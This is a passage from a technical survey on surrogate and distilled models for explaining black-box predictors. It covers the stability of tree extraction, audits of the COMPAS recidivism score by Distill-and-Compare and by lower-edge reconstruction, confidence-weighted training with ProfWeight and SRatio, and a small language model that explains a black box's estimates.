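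Repeatability also depends on how the inputs are drawn. Three-level trees had more repeatable structures when Zhou and colleagues drew each feature independently than when they added noise to real records. Independent draws cover more unusual combinations of features, which makes it easier to tell candidates apart. However, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the differences between candidates may concern patients who hardly ever occur.

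### Testing one split at a time

*Approximation Trees*, a 2018 paper that Hooker also co-wrote, applies the same idea to each split of a decision tree. At every node, the program compares the best split with its rivals by Gini impurity and draws more inputs until a repeat run would probably choose the same split. If the current sample of *n* inputs gives a *p*-value of *p*, the next sample size is *n*(*Z*_α/*Z*_p)².

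The researchers first tested it on a forest trained on simulated data with an almost tree-shaped pattern. They built 100 trees from this forest at each of three limits on the number of inputs per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was one million. Agreement with the forest was about 95% and barely changed with the limit, so high fidelity did not mean that the structure was stable.

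A more realistic test used a depression questionnaire with 88 questions. Drawing 4,500 inputs once for the whole tree gave 100 different trees in 100 runs. Drawing up to 500,000 inputs per split gave only six structures in 100 runs, and 86 of the runs produced the same one. With that tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time.

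Other data sets were harder. On a car data set, the number of structures fell only from 70 to 41, and the most common one appeared in 13 runs. On a red wine data set, the number fell from 100 to 26. The trees in these experiments had up to 31 splits, so one tree could need more than 15 million queries. Even if each split had a 95% chance of coming out the same, all 31 would match only about 20% of the time.

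Zhou and colleagues compared their newer test with this one, using at most 100,000 inputs for each. The split-by-split method returned its most common tree in 80% of runs on the mammogram data but only 14% on the cell data. They suspect that testing splits in sequence controls the overall error less well because each decision depends on earlier ones. The input limit may also have mattered, since the 2018 study reported 69% on breast cancer data with deeper trees and a limit five times as high.

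The 2018 paper also has a rule that stops splitting a node when the forest's predictions there vary no more than its own uncertainty would produce by chance. In a simulation where a single split was correct, 497 of 500 trees split at the root and none split again. On the depression data, the trees reached their depth limit before the rule stopped them, which suggests the forest had learned more than a tree of that size could represent.

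### Repeating the split, or changing the sampling

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, choose each split by vote instead of using the test. At each node, their program repeatedly draws fresh inputs and finds the best split, about 100 times in all, then keeps the most common feature and threshold. They prove that a split converges as the sample grows if the best split is unique and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

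Voting across runs does not reliably resolve a near-tie. In the age and cholesterol example, with a gap of 0.1 points, a vote over 100 runs of 1,000 inputs each would still wrongly choose cholesterol about 30% of the time. Pooling the same 100,000 inputs would lower that to 25%.

In Lu and Lee's simulation, eight of nine splits used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97%, but there were only two features to choose from. To save computing time, they use the vote only for the upper splits that people will read and grow ordinary subtrees below them. For house prices in Boston, the resulting tree had a mean squared error of 14.9, compared with 10.9 for the forest it imitated and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. These figures measure accuracy, not repeatability, and the tree's score includes the large subtrees that people aren't expected to read.

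The same data show the limits of repeatability. The tree from the forest relied mainly on social status, the number of rooms and air pollution, while a tree from a support vector machine relied on social status, crime and the number of rooms. Lu and Lee regard both as valid and suggest choosing the one that suits the client's interests. That is risky advice if the client wants to know what affects house prices, because each tree describes only its own black box.

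Local surrogates have the same problem. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a similar test to decide how many random variations of an input LIME needs. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, S-LIME's most common ordered list of five features appeared in 55% of runs on the mammogram data and 93% on the cell data. More samples aren't always the best remedy. *GLIME* (2023) measures stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. It reports that LIME's explanations of images scored only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples at the default setting. Drawing and weighting the samples differently gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400.

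### Imitating a Bayesian model

Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, first fit a flexible Bayesian model without regard to readability, which gives a probability distribution for each prediction instead of a single number. They then look for the simple model whose predictions are closest to those of the flexible model. Some earlier researchers had built a preference for simple models into the Bayesian prior. Afrabandpey and colleagues object to this because readability is a preference of the user, and a prior should express beliefs about the data.

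With *f* for the flexible model and *g* for a tree, their objective is

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_f(y\mid z_s)\,\|\,p_g(y\mid z_s)\big]+\alpha\cdot\text{leaves}(g)$$

The inputs are *z*₁ to *z*_S, and α now stands for the penalty per leaf. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose *f* predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 2. A leaf that predicts 22 with the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5. A leaf that predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 1 has a divergence of 0.81, because it understates the uncertainty in *f*'s prediction.

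The researchers compared trees fitted to a Bayesian ensemble with trees fitted directly to the data. At moderate sizes, the trees fitted to the ensemble predicted the true outcomes significantly better on every data set. The evidence on stability is much weaker. The researchers resampled the training data ten times, built a tree each time, and scored how much the two trees in each of the 45 pairs differed in features and thresholds, with lower scores meaning more stable trees.

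| Data set | Fitted directly | Fitted to the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Baseball salaries | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Car insurance risk | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Bike rentals | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Wine quality | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Only the difference for body fat was significant, although the abstract says that the method generates more stable models. That result comes from only ten trees per method. The improvement was probably small partly because these trees learned only from the original training inputs. The Bayesian model supplied smoother labels, but the deep nodes still had few cases.

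The approach can, however, show uncertainty in the black box, which Zhou and colleagues leave out. A Bayesian model represents many plausible models, and an analyst can fit a surrogate to each. Afrabandpey and colleagues did this for a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. Early in training, some surrogates treated the upper loop as evidence for a 3 and others as evidence for an 8. After training, the surrogates largely agreed.

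### Reporting the variation

Some recent methods report how much a surrogate varies instead of trying to settle on one structure. In *$\phi$-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) fit a linear surrogate to a black box's most influential features and refit it on resampled inputs. They report the surrogate's fidelity and a stability score, which is the average of 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* is the relative change in the coefficients. If every refit changes the coefficients by 25%, the score is 0.8.

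Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (*Interpretable AI with local distillation*, 2026) fit a separate linear model for each case. They use the black box to decide which training cases count as similar, and they pull the linear model's prediction towards the black box's. They refit the model many times with a little random noise added to the fitting objective, to see which features it selects consistently. They prove that the selection probabilities change little when the training outcomes change slightly.

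On car fuel economy data, their local models had a mean squared error of 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the black box and 10.81 for a single linear model. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy for the least efficient cars but not for the most efficient. But these models learn mainly from the true outcomes, so a feature they select consistently isn't necessarily one the black box uses.

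## Auditing the COMPAS risk score without querying it

Drawing more inputs helps only if the analyst can get them scored, which outside auditors of COMPAS can't do. COMPAS is a proprietary score that courts and jails in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and outsiders have only tables of past cases. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, on a scale from 1 to 10, and matched them with each defendant's earlier and later arrests. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* repeats its finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have a high score than white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which owns COMPAS and is now called equivant, denied that this showed bias.

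In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) worked out what an auditor can learn from such a table alone. Their method needs each person's features, score and actual outcome, but no queries to the model. (This is a different Tan from the one on the SymTorch paper.)

### Two models from one table

The auditor trains two models on the same people and the same features. The mimic model predicts the score and is a surrogate in the usual sense. The outcome model ignores the score and predicts the actual outcome, such as whether the defendant reoffended. For instance, the mimic model shows how the score changes with age, and the outcome model shows how much of that change the outcomes support.

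Both models have to belong to the same readable class. If one were more flexible than the other, a difference between them might reflect that and not the black box. The auditor must also be able to subtract one model from the other, and there is no obvious way to subtract two decision trees that test different features in a different order. Additive models make it easy:

$$g(\hat y)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

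Here *ŷ* is the prediction, *h*₀ is a constant, and each *h*ᵢ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. The optional terms *h*ᵢⱼ let two features interact, so that being young could affect the prediction more for men than for women. For the mimic model, *g* leaves the prediction unchanged. For the outcome model, *g* turns a probability *p* into its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Tan and colleagues used iGAM, a type of additive model that builds each curve from many short trees.

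Suppose being 20 years old adds 0.5 in the mimic model and 0.3 in the outcome model. The score then assigns 0.2 more risk to that age than the outcomes warrant.

### Calibration

The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale. The Chicago Police Department scores people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The observed risk hardly changes below 350 and then climbs sharply. A feature that raised people's scores from 100 to 300 would therefore look important in the mimic model, although it made almost no difference to their risk.

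Tan and colleagues correct this by learning a rising curve that converts the scores so that they relate linearly to the log-odds of the outcome, then training the mimic model on the converted scores. COMPAS did not need this step because the relationship between its scores and the log-odds was already close to linear.

The comparison can find only errors that differ between people with the same score. If a score overstated everyone's risk, calibration would remove that error before the audit began.

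### Intervals on the difference

With *s*ᵢ for a feature's curve in the mimic model and *o*ᵢ for its curve in the outcome model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference at one value of the feature is

$$\bar s_i-\bar o_i\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\mathrm{Var}(o_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,o_i)}$$

To estimate these quantities, the researchers repeatedly split the data at two levels, train both models on every split, and measure how much the average curves vary between the outer splits. They include the covariance because an unusual sample of people shifts both curves at once.

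Tan and colleagues describe the COMPAS models as agreeing wherever their intervals overlap, but the models could still differ significantly in some of those places. Suppose that each curve has a standard error of 0.1 and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the curves then also has a standard error of 0.1, so any gap above 0.196 is significant at the 5% level. But the curves' 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 0.392.

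The graph can also show a difference where none exists. Each interval covers a single value, so a graph of 50 ages would show two or three false differences on average. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which makes them somewhat rarer.

### Two scores with known inputs

The researchers first tried the method on scores whose formulas they knew. One predicted whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012 with this formula and trained a mimic model on 40 features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of 0.

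The Chicago police released 16 features and said that their risk score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they carried information about shootings that the score left out.

These are good results, but in both cases the auditors had the inputs that mattered. If the data include everything the score uses, a mimic model can reproduce the score without giving weight to race. Neither test shows what happens when important inputs are missing.

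### What the comparison found

The COMPAS data covered fewer than 7,000 people with known outcomes. Tan and colleagues compared the two models on four features:

- **Prior offences:** The models agreed over most of the range.
- **Age:** They were similar between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic model gave a low risk, while the outcome model gave its highest. They also differed above 70.
- **Race:** The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes warranted.
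- **Gender:** The mimic model gave women a higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and men a lower one.

The evidence on age is limited for the youngest and oldest people, since only 3% of the sample (roughly 200 people) was between 18 and 20 and only 0.5% (roughly 35 people) was over 70. The researchers also found strong interactions between very young age and other features, such as gender and the type of charge. If COMPAS cannot represent interactions, it might use a low score for all teenagers as a crude substitute.

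The finding on race depends on the outcomes being a fair standard, and Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have affected those outcomes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model already overstates their risk, and the true gap is larger than the one in the graph.

The next table shows how closely several kinds of mimic model matched each score, measured by root mean squared error in the score's units (lower is better). Lending Club is a company that rates personal loans.

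| Score | Range | Linear | Additive | Additive, with interactions | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of two points is large on a ten-point scale. If all ten COMPAS scores were equally common, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 2.87, so the additive model would explain only about half of the variance. Its graphs, one curve per feature, are easy to read, but the model copies COMPAS rather poorly. The paper doesn't report running times.

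For Lending Club, the most informative result was an interaction between having a mortgage and the year of the loan. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default much more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed a far weaker effect, which may mean the company was slow to update its score.

### Testing for missing features

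A random forest, which can represent far more complicated patterns, copied COMPAS no better than the additive model did. The amount of training data also made little difference. Adding another 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the mimic model's error from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to just 2.1. The most likely remaining explanation is that COMPAS uses information missing from ProPublica's data.

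Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the data lack an important feature. If one is missing, the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model should be positively correlated. For example, two defendants might have the same age and record, but only one is unemployed. If COMPAS counts unemployment, and unemployment does make reoffending more likely, but the data don't record it, both models must treat the two men alike. Their errors for each man will then tend to be in the same direction.

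For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. Two other measures of correlation gave similar results. For the other three scores, every interval lay between −0.03 and 0.03.

A correlation of 0.1 is small, and it could also arise if both models were too simple in the same way, though this is less likely because the forest did no better. A more serious limitation is that the test detects only missing features that both affect the score and help predict the outcome. If COMPAS gave points for something that has no bearing on reoffending, which an auditor would particularly want to know, the mimic model would make errors but the outcome model would not, and the test would find nothing.

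### Rebuilding COMPAS from its lower edge

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that missing inputs make this kind of analysis invalid. They think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS, but if age is correlated with questionnaire answers the auditor can't see, the curve for age will absorb the effect of those answers.

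The public data lack much of the information that COMPAS collects. The full questionnaire has 137 items. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of these measure a person's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. But some of those inputs are subscales, which combine several items. Rudin and colleagues count 26 items that feed the subscales of the general score. The public data contain four of them, and lack all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse.

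They therefore looked for a part of COMPAS they could isolate. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and three subscales. Only the two ages can lower it, so someone with no record, whose first arrest is the current one, should have the lowest possible score for their age. On a graph of scores against age, such people would form the lower edge of the cloud of points, and this edge would show the effect of age alone. If the guide's formula were right, the edge would be a straight line.

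It was a curve. For the general score, before its conversion to the ten-point scale, the researchers estimated it as

$$f_{\text{age}}(a)=\begin{cases}-0.056a-0.181 & a\le 33.27\\-0.033a-0.961 & 33.27<a<49.82\\-0.021a-1.534 & a\ge 49.82\end{cases}$$

One more year of age lowers the score almost three times as much at 25 as at 60. The violence score falls even more steeply at first, by 0.205 per year up to about age 22.

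The company replied that its guide was an informal description, not a technical document. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this to mean that COMPAS may indeed transform age before weighting it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still presents the violence score as a simple weighted sum.

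This clever method only partly gets around the missing items. It assumes that at almost every age, someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers could not check this for the work and education or substance abuse subscales. If hardly any 18-year-old has a steady job, even the lowest scores at 18 will include some points for employment, and the curve will be too steep at the young end. The curve is also based on only about 100 people.

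### A different answer on race

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely reduced the error, from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.533 to 0.524 for a random forest. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica had found a strong effect of race after controlling for both, but its model put age into three broad groups, which fits the curve badly.

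The criticism of ProPublica's age groups is fair. The small change in error is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature can matter a lot to one group while explaining little of the overall variation. Suppose Black defendants make up half of the sample and race is unrelated to the other features. A fall in error from 0.573 to 0.562 then corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups, which equals the difference between a 20-year-old and a 24-year-old on the researchers' curve.

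Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found the same pattern with neighbourhoods. Jabri's models explained 64% to 65% of the variance in the Broward scores. Defendants' neighbourhoods accounted for only 3.7% to 6.7% of the explained variance but 19% to 24% of the gap between Black and white defendants. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about peers and surroundings, and a defendant's address may stand in for the answers, so these results do not prove that COMPAS uses neighbourhoods.

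Rudin and colleagues also found only a weak dependence on criminal history, whereas Tan's mimic model showed a clear effect of prior offences. The weak result may be due to the data. The company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer lower edge and accepted that cleaner data might reveal the dependence.

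Some of the scores may be wrong. One defendant with 22 arrests, including several for violence, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Rudin and colleagues suspect that staff entered such records incorrectly or left them out. No surrogate can reproduce these errors, so they limit the fidelity of any audit based on recorded scores.

### How two surrogates of one score can disagree

The two studies even differ on the youngest defendants. Tan's mimic model gives 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, but the curve from the lower edge is highest at 18. Both curves can describe the same scores. The mimic model's curve shows how average scores differ by age among people with similar recorded features, so it includes the effect of any unrecorded answers that vary with age. If teenagers tend to report fewer drug problems, for example, this will appear in the mimic model as an effect of youth.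 The lower edge is meant to exclude the effect of such answers.

The same thing can happen with race. Suppose COMPAS adds 2 points for unemployment and doesn't use race, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are unemployed. If the data omit employment, a mimic model will add 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points for belonging to group A. If the auditor removes race, the model will shift some of those points to other features correlated with employment, such as neighbourhood. The two mimic models may be almost equally faithful to COMPAS but give different explanations of its scores.

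Correlated features cause trouble even if nothing is missing. When two features are nearly identical, a score that gives 2 points to the first is almost indistinguishable from one that gives 1 point to each. Rudin and colleagues mention a sensible response from 2019, in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. This gives a range for the dependence on race, which conveys the uncertainty better than a single curve.

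Distill-and-Compare has some protection that a lone surrogate lacks. In the example, suppose unemployment also raises the real risk of reoffending by the equivalent of 2 points. The outcome model will then also add 0.4 points for group A, and the difference between the models will be zero. If unemployment raises the real risk by only 1 point, the outcome model will add 0.2, leaving a difference of 0.2. This difference is genuine because the score gives unemployment too much weight, which harms group A more, although the audit can't identify unemployment as the cause.

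The objection about missing inputs is therefore a strong reason not to read the mimic model's curves as the COMPAS formula, but a weaker reason to doubt the comparison with outcomes. Rudin and colleagues ask whether the score depends on race beyond age and criminal history. Tan and colleagues include race, even though the black box may not use it, because they want to know whether the score treats groups differently from what the outcomes support, which can happen even if the formula never uses race.

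### Later audits of recorded scores

The answer also depends on how long a period of reoffending the auditor counts. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared people of different races within the same COMPAS risk group. They detected no racial difference in reoffending over short periods, but one appeared in the low-risk group after about nine months. An outcome model trained on six months of records could therefore give a different result on race from one trained on two years.

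Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) blame disputes like the one over COMPAS largely on auditors' poor access to data in *Access Denied*. They simulated audits of a recidivism model and a healthcare coverage model, and found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing or altering details in individual records, could make even simple comparisons between groups unreliable. Distill-and-Compare needs more from the data than those comparisons do.

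Companies can also use recorded scores to help keep a model private. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, a 2026 paper on cybersecurity scores, trains a surrogate on a rating platform's past scores to predict how a fix would change an organisation's rating. It uses a surrogate partly so that the platform doesn't have to expose its scoring engine.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the closest recent method to Distill-and-Compare, though theirs doesn't build a surrogate. They train a random forest on outcomes and use it to group people whose features predict the outcome in similar ways into "pockets". On a separate sample, they measure the black box's average error in each pocket and the difference in that error between demographic groups. They report pockets with too few people as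 untested.

The method separates two causes of a racial gap that a single curve for race would combine. In synthetic data based on a real algorithm for choosing patients for extra care, the predictions showed no detectable error overall, but they were too low in a subgroup with a third of the records, where patients were sickest. Black patients were over-represented in that subgroup, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. In simulations with an error planted for one group, the method located the error better than the best alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when the error involved a feature unrelated to the outcome. Tan's test for missing inputs would overlook the same kind of feature.

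## Transferring a deep network's confidence to a decision tree

Unlike the COMPAS auditors, who had only a table of recorded scores, engineers at a semiconductor plant had full access to their model but wanted to work with a simpler one. The plant etches metal from wafers, each of which holds many chips, and measuring the amount removed is slow and expensive. A neural network with five hidden layers used 5,104 readings to predict whether the amount would be too low, too high or within specification, and it was right on 91.2% of wafers. The engineer who ran the process was used to decision trees, but an ordinary CART tree was right on only 74.3%.

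*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) improved the tree with a method called ProfWeight. The tree still learns from the true outcomes rather than the network's answers, and the network only determines how much each training example counts.

### From confidence to weights

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Attach a probe to each of several layers. A probe is a linear classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and outputs a probability for each class.
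3. Train the simple model on unweighted data and measure its error.
4. Keep only the probes that are more accurate than the simple model, by a chosen margin.
5. Give each training example a weight equal to the average confidence of these probes in its true label.
6. Retrain the simple model on the weighted data.

With *K* for the set of probes kept and *p*ᵤ for the probabilities from probe *u*, the weight of an example *x*ᵢ with true label *y*ᵢ is

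$$w_i=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u\in K}p_u(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The idea is that a network can classify an easy example from its early layers, but a hard one only from layers near the end, if at all. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Probe | Probe's accuracy | Confidence, easy wafer | Confidence, hard wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
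| 4 | 85% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the tree is 74% accurate, only probes 3 to 5 count. The easy wafer gets a weight of 0.96 and the hard one 0.55. The last probe alone would have given them much closer weights, 0.99 and 0.90.

Suppose a leaf of the tree contains three hard wafers with too much metal removed and two easy ones within specification. Without weights, the leaf predicts "too much" by three to two, but the weights total 1.65 for the hard wafers and 1.93 for the easy ones, so the weighted prediction is "within specification". The weights also affect the choice of tests in the tree, because they enter the impurity calculation.

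In a second version, a small neural network learns to turn the confidences into weights. A penalty keeps the average weight near 1, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise minimize the training loss.

### The theoretical justification

The theory treats the simple model as if it had learned from a distorted version of the data. Let *P*(*x*|*y*) be the true share of inputs *x* within class *y*, and *P*_M(*x*|*y*) the share in the distorted version. Weighting each example by *P*/*P*_M would undo the distortion. For instance, if some kind of wafer is half as common as it should be, each one counts double. The weights average to 1, because multiplying each by its share *P*_M and adding up gives the sum of *P*, which is 1.

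Dhurandhar and colleagues try to justify the penalty with a theorem stating the converse, that among weights of the form *P*/*Q*, where *Q* comes from some simple model, only the correct ones average to 1. The theorem is false. Suppose a class contains three kinds of wafer with true shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and distorted shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The correct weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If *Q* is 1/3 for every kind, the weights are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which also average to 1 under the distorted shares (0.5 + 0.375 + 0.125). Even if the theorem were true, it would not cover the simpler version, because an average confidence is not a ratio of this kind.

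The case for ProfWeight therefore rests on its results. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (2018) found the theory unconvincing and could imagine the opposite intuition, that a simple model should focus on hard examples because they mark the boundary between classes more precisely.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) works out when linear classifiers learn better from hard examples and when they learn better from easy ones. If data are plentiful, the builder keeps a fixed share of them, and an excellent model judges their difficulty, hard examples are best when the labels are also excellent and easy examples are best when the labels are poor. Decision trees may behave differently, but the result suggests that ProfWeight should help most where many labels are wrong or unpredictable.

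### Results on photographs and wafers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained the teacher, a network of 15 residual units (blocks of layers), on 30,000 photographs, and it was 84.5% accurate. The students had 3 to 9 units and learned from 20,000 other photographs. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training method | 3 units | 5 units | 7 units | 9 units |
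|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 73.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| Distillation | 65.8% | 70.1% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Weighted by final confidence | 76.3% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| ProfWeight, averaged | 76.6% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| ProfWeight, learned weights | 77.5% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 81.7% |

The paper describes the gain as 3 to 4 points, but the better version of ProfWeight gained 2.5 to 4.4, depending on the student. Weighting by the network's final confidence alone gained 2.2 to 3.1, so the earlier layers added little. Distillation did worse than ordinary training, which suggests that this baseline was poorly tuned.

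These students are still neural networks that people can't interpret, so the experiment tests compression. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a recent example of such work, software that distils a large model for tabular data into a small network or an ensemble of trees to make predictions faster.

The wafer experiment did use an interpretable student model. The data covered 100,023 wafers in production order, with the first 70% for training and the rest for testing, because a factory needs predictions about future wafers.

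| How the CART tree was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 74.3% |
| Distillation | 75.6% |
| Weighted by final confidence | 77.1% |
| Tree extraction (Bastani and colleagues' method) | 77.5% |
| ProfWeight, averaged | 87.3% |
| ProfWeight, learned weights | 87.4% |

The gain of 13 percentage points cuts the error rate in half. Here the earlier layers accounted for most of it, probably because an accurate network's last layer assigns nearly full confidence to almost every example, so the final confidences barely differ. The comparison with tree extraction is a little unfair, since that method is designed to match the network's predictions rather than the true outcomes.

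### What the improved tree says about the network

ProfWeight needs the network's activations, which an outside auditor rarely has, and it isn't designed to produce a faithful surrogate. The paper reports no fidelity figures, tree sizes or running times, but its accuracy figures limit how often the tree and the network can agree. The network is right on 91.2% of wafers and the weighted tree on 87.3%, so they agree on between 78.5% and 96.1%. For the unweighted tree, the range is 65.5% to 83.1%. Weighting probably increased agreement, but the ranges overlap, so it may not have.

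The researchers gave the engineer a list of the improved tree's most important features, including certain pressures and the time since the last cleaning. The list may well help improve the etching process, but it is weak evidence about which features the network uses, because the training does not reward the tree for using the same ones.

### Dividing by the simple model's confidence

Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2019), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, extended the method to other kinds of teacher. Their version, SRatio, divides the teacher's confidence in the true label by the simple model's own:

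$$w(x)=\frac{\text{teacher's confidence in the true label}}{\text{simple model's confidence in the true label}}$$

If the ratio exceeds a cap, which the builder chooses by cross-validation, the weight becomes zero. Suppose the unweighted tree gives the true label a probability of 0.95 for the easy wafer and 0.25 for the hard one. The new weights are 0.96/0.95 ≈ 1.0 and 0.55/0.25 = 2.2, so the hard wafer counts for more. SRatio gives more weight to examples that the teacher predicts well but the simple model predicts poorly. The cap removes examples that seem too hard for the simple model to learn, which were fewer than 1% of training examples in the experiments.

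Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that a weighted loss of this kind, plus a constant, is an upper bound on the simple model's ordinary loss when the weights are at least 1. But any weights of at least 1 give an upper bound, because they cannot reduce the loss on any example, so the proof is no reason to prefer this ratio.

SRatio can run on output probabilities alone, but the reported experiments averaged the teacher's confidence over probes or over partial ensembles (the first 10 trees, the first 20 and so on up to 100). The experiments covered six public data sets, two kinds of teacher and two kinds of simple model, for a total of 24 combinations. SRatio was the best method in 14 of them and tied for best in the other 10.

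However, the gains were small. In the 12 combinations with a decision tree, the error fell by 0.9 points on average and never by more than 2.4. Weighting by the whole ensemble's confidence, without the division, reduced it by less than 0.1 points. On one data set, the tree's error was about 25%, compared with 11% to 13% for the teachers, and no weighting reduced the tree's error by more than 0.4 points. A small tree may be unable to represent some patterns, however the training examples are weighted.

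### Learning which examples to use

Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, use a search to find out whether easy or hard training examples are better, rather than deciding in advance. They measure the teacher's uncertainty about each example using only the teacher's output probabilities. An optimizer adjusts seven parameters that set how often to sample each level of uncertainty, trains a simple model on the sample, checks its accuracy and repeats. The best samples usually mixed easy and hard examples.

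The gains were large for very small models and shrank as the models grew. On a letter recognition task with a random forest as the teacher, the F1 score improved by 41% for a tree of depth 5 and by 1% for a tree of depth 10.

The teacher and the simple model can use different features. In one experiment, a neural network read surnames letter by letter to predict nationality, while a tree checked for short groups of letters. At depth 3, the ordinary tree's rules for Polish names amounted to "contains *k* but not *v*", and only 3% of the names they picked out were Polish. The new rule was "contains *ski* but neither *b* nor *kin*", and 25% of the names it picked out were Polish. But it found only 21% of the Polish names, while the old rules found 86%. The search was limited to 3,000 iterations, each of which trains a tree.

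*Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) criticizes example weights for often being heuristic and lacking probabilistic guarantees. Its method learns each weight as the probability that the outcome is predictable from the available features.

### A small model that explains itself

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, use a very different kind of student. Their black box estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise an American high-school student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. The method has four steps:

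1. Split each estimate into a baseline, a contribution from each feature, one interaction between two features, and a residual for whatever is left. This requires only the black box's outputs.
2. Have a large language model describe the main contributions in words and recommend for or against the course.
3. Check each description automatically and repair those that fail.
4. Fine-tune a small language model, Gemma 4 E2B, to produce the estimate, the sum and the description from the young person's profile alone.

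For one boy, the black box's estimate breaks down as follows, rounded to three decimals:

0.229 − 0.046 − 0.041 + 0.038 + 0.031 − 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.215

The first number is the average effect. The next four are the contributions of his type of school, mathematics score, family's socioeconomic status and educational expectations. The sixth is the interaction between his mathematics score and the school's climate, and the seventh is the residual.

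The roughly 7,300 descriptions cost less than $4, and fine-tuning took about 35 minutes on a powerful laptop. The finished model gives an answer in about ten seconds without a network connection, so the records stay on the machine.

Pan and colleagues check the small model's faithfulness in four layers:

- The stated terms must add up to the estimate, and every number in the description must come from that sum.
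- The features it names must be the ones that matter to the black box, or to the true effect in a simulation.
- Its recommendations must match those of the black box, or the correct ones in a simulation.
- It should not recommend the course to people whom the course would harm.

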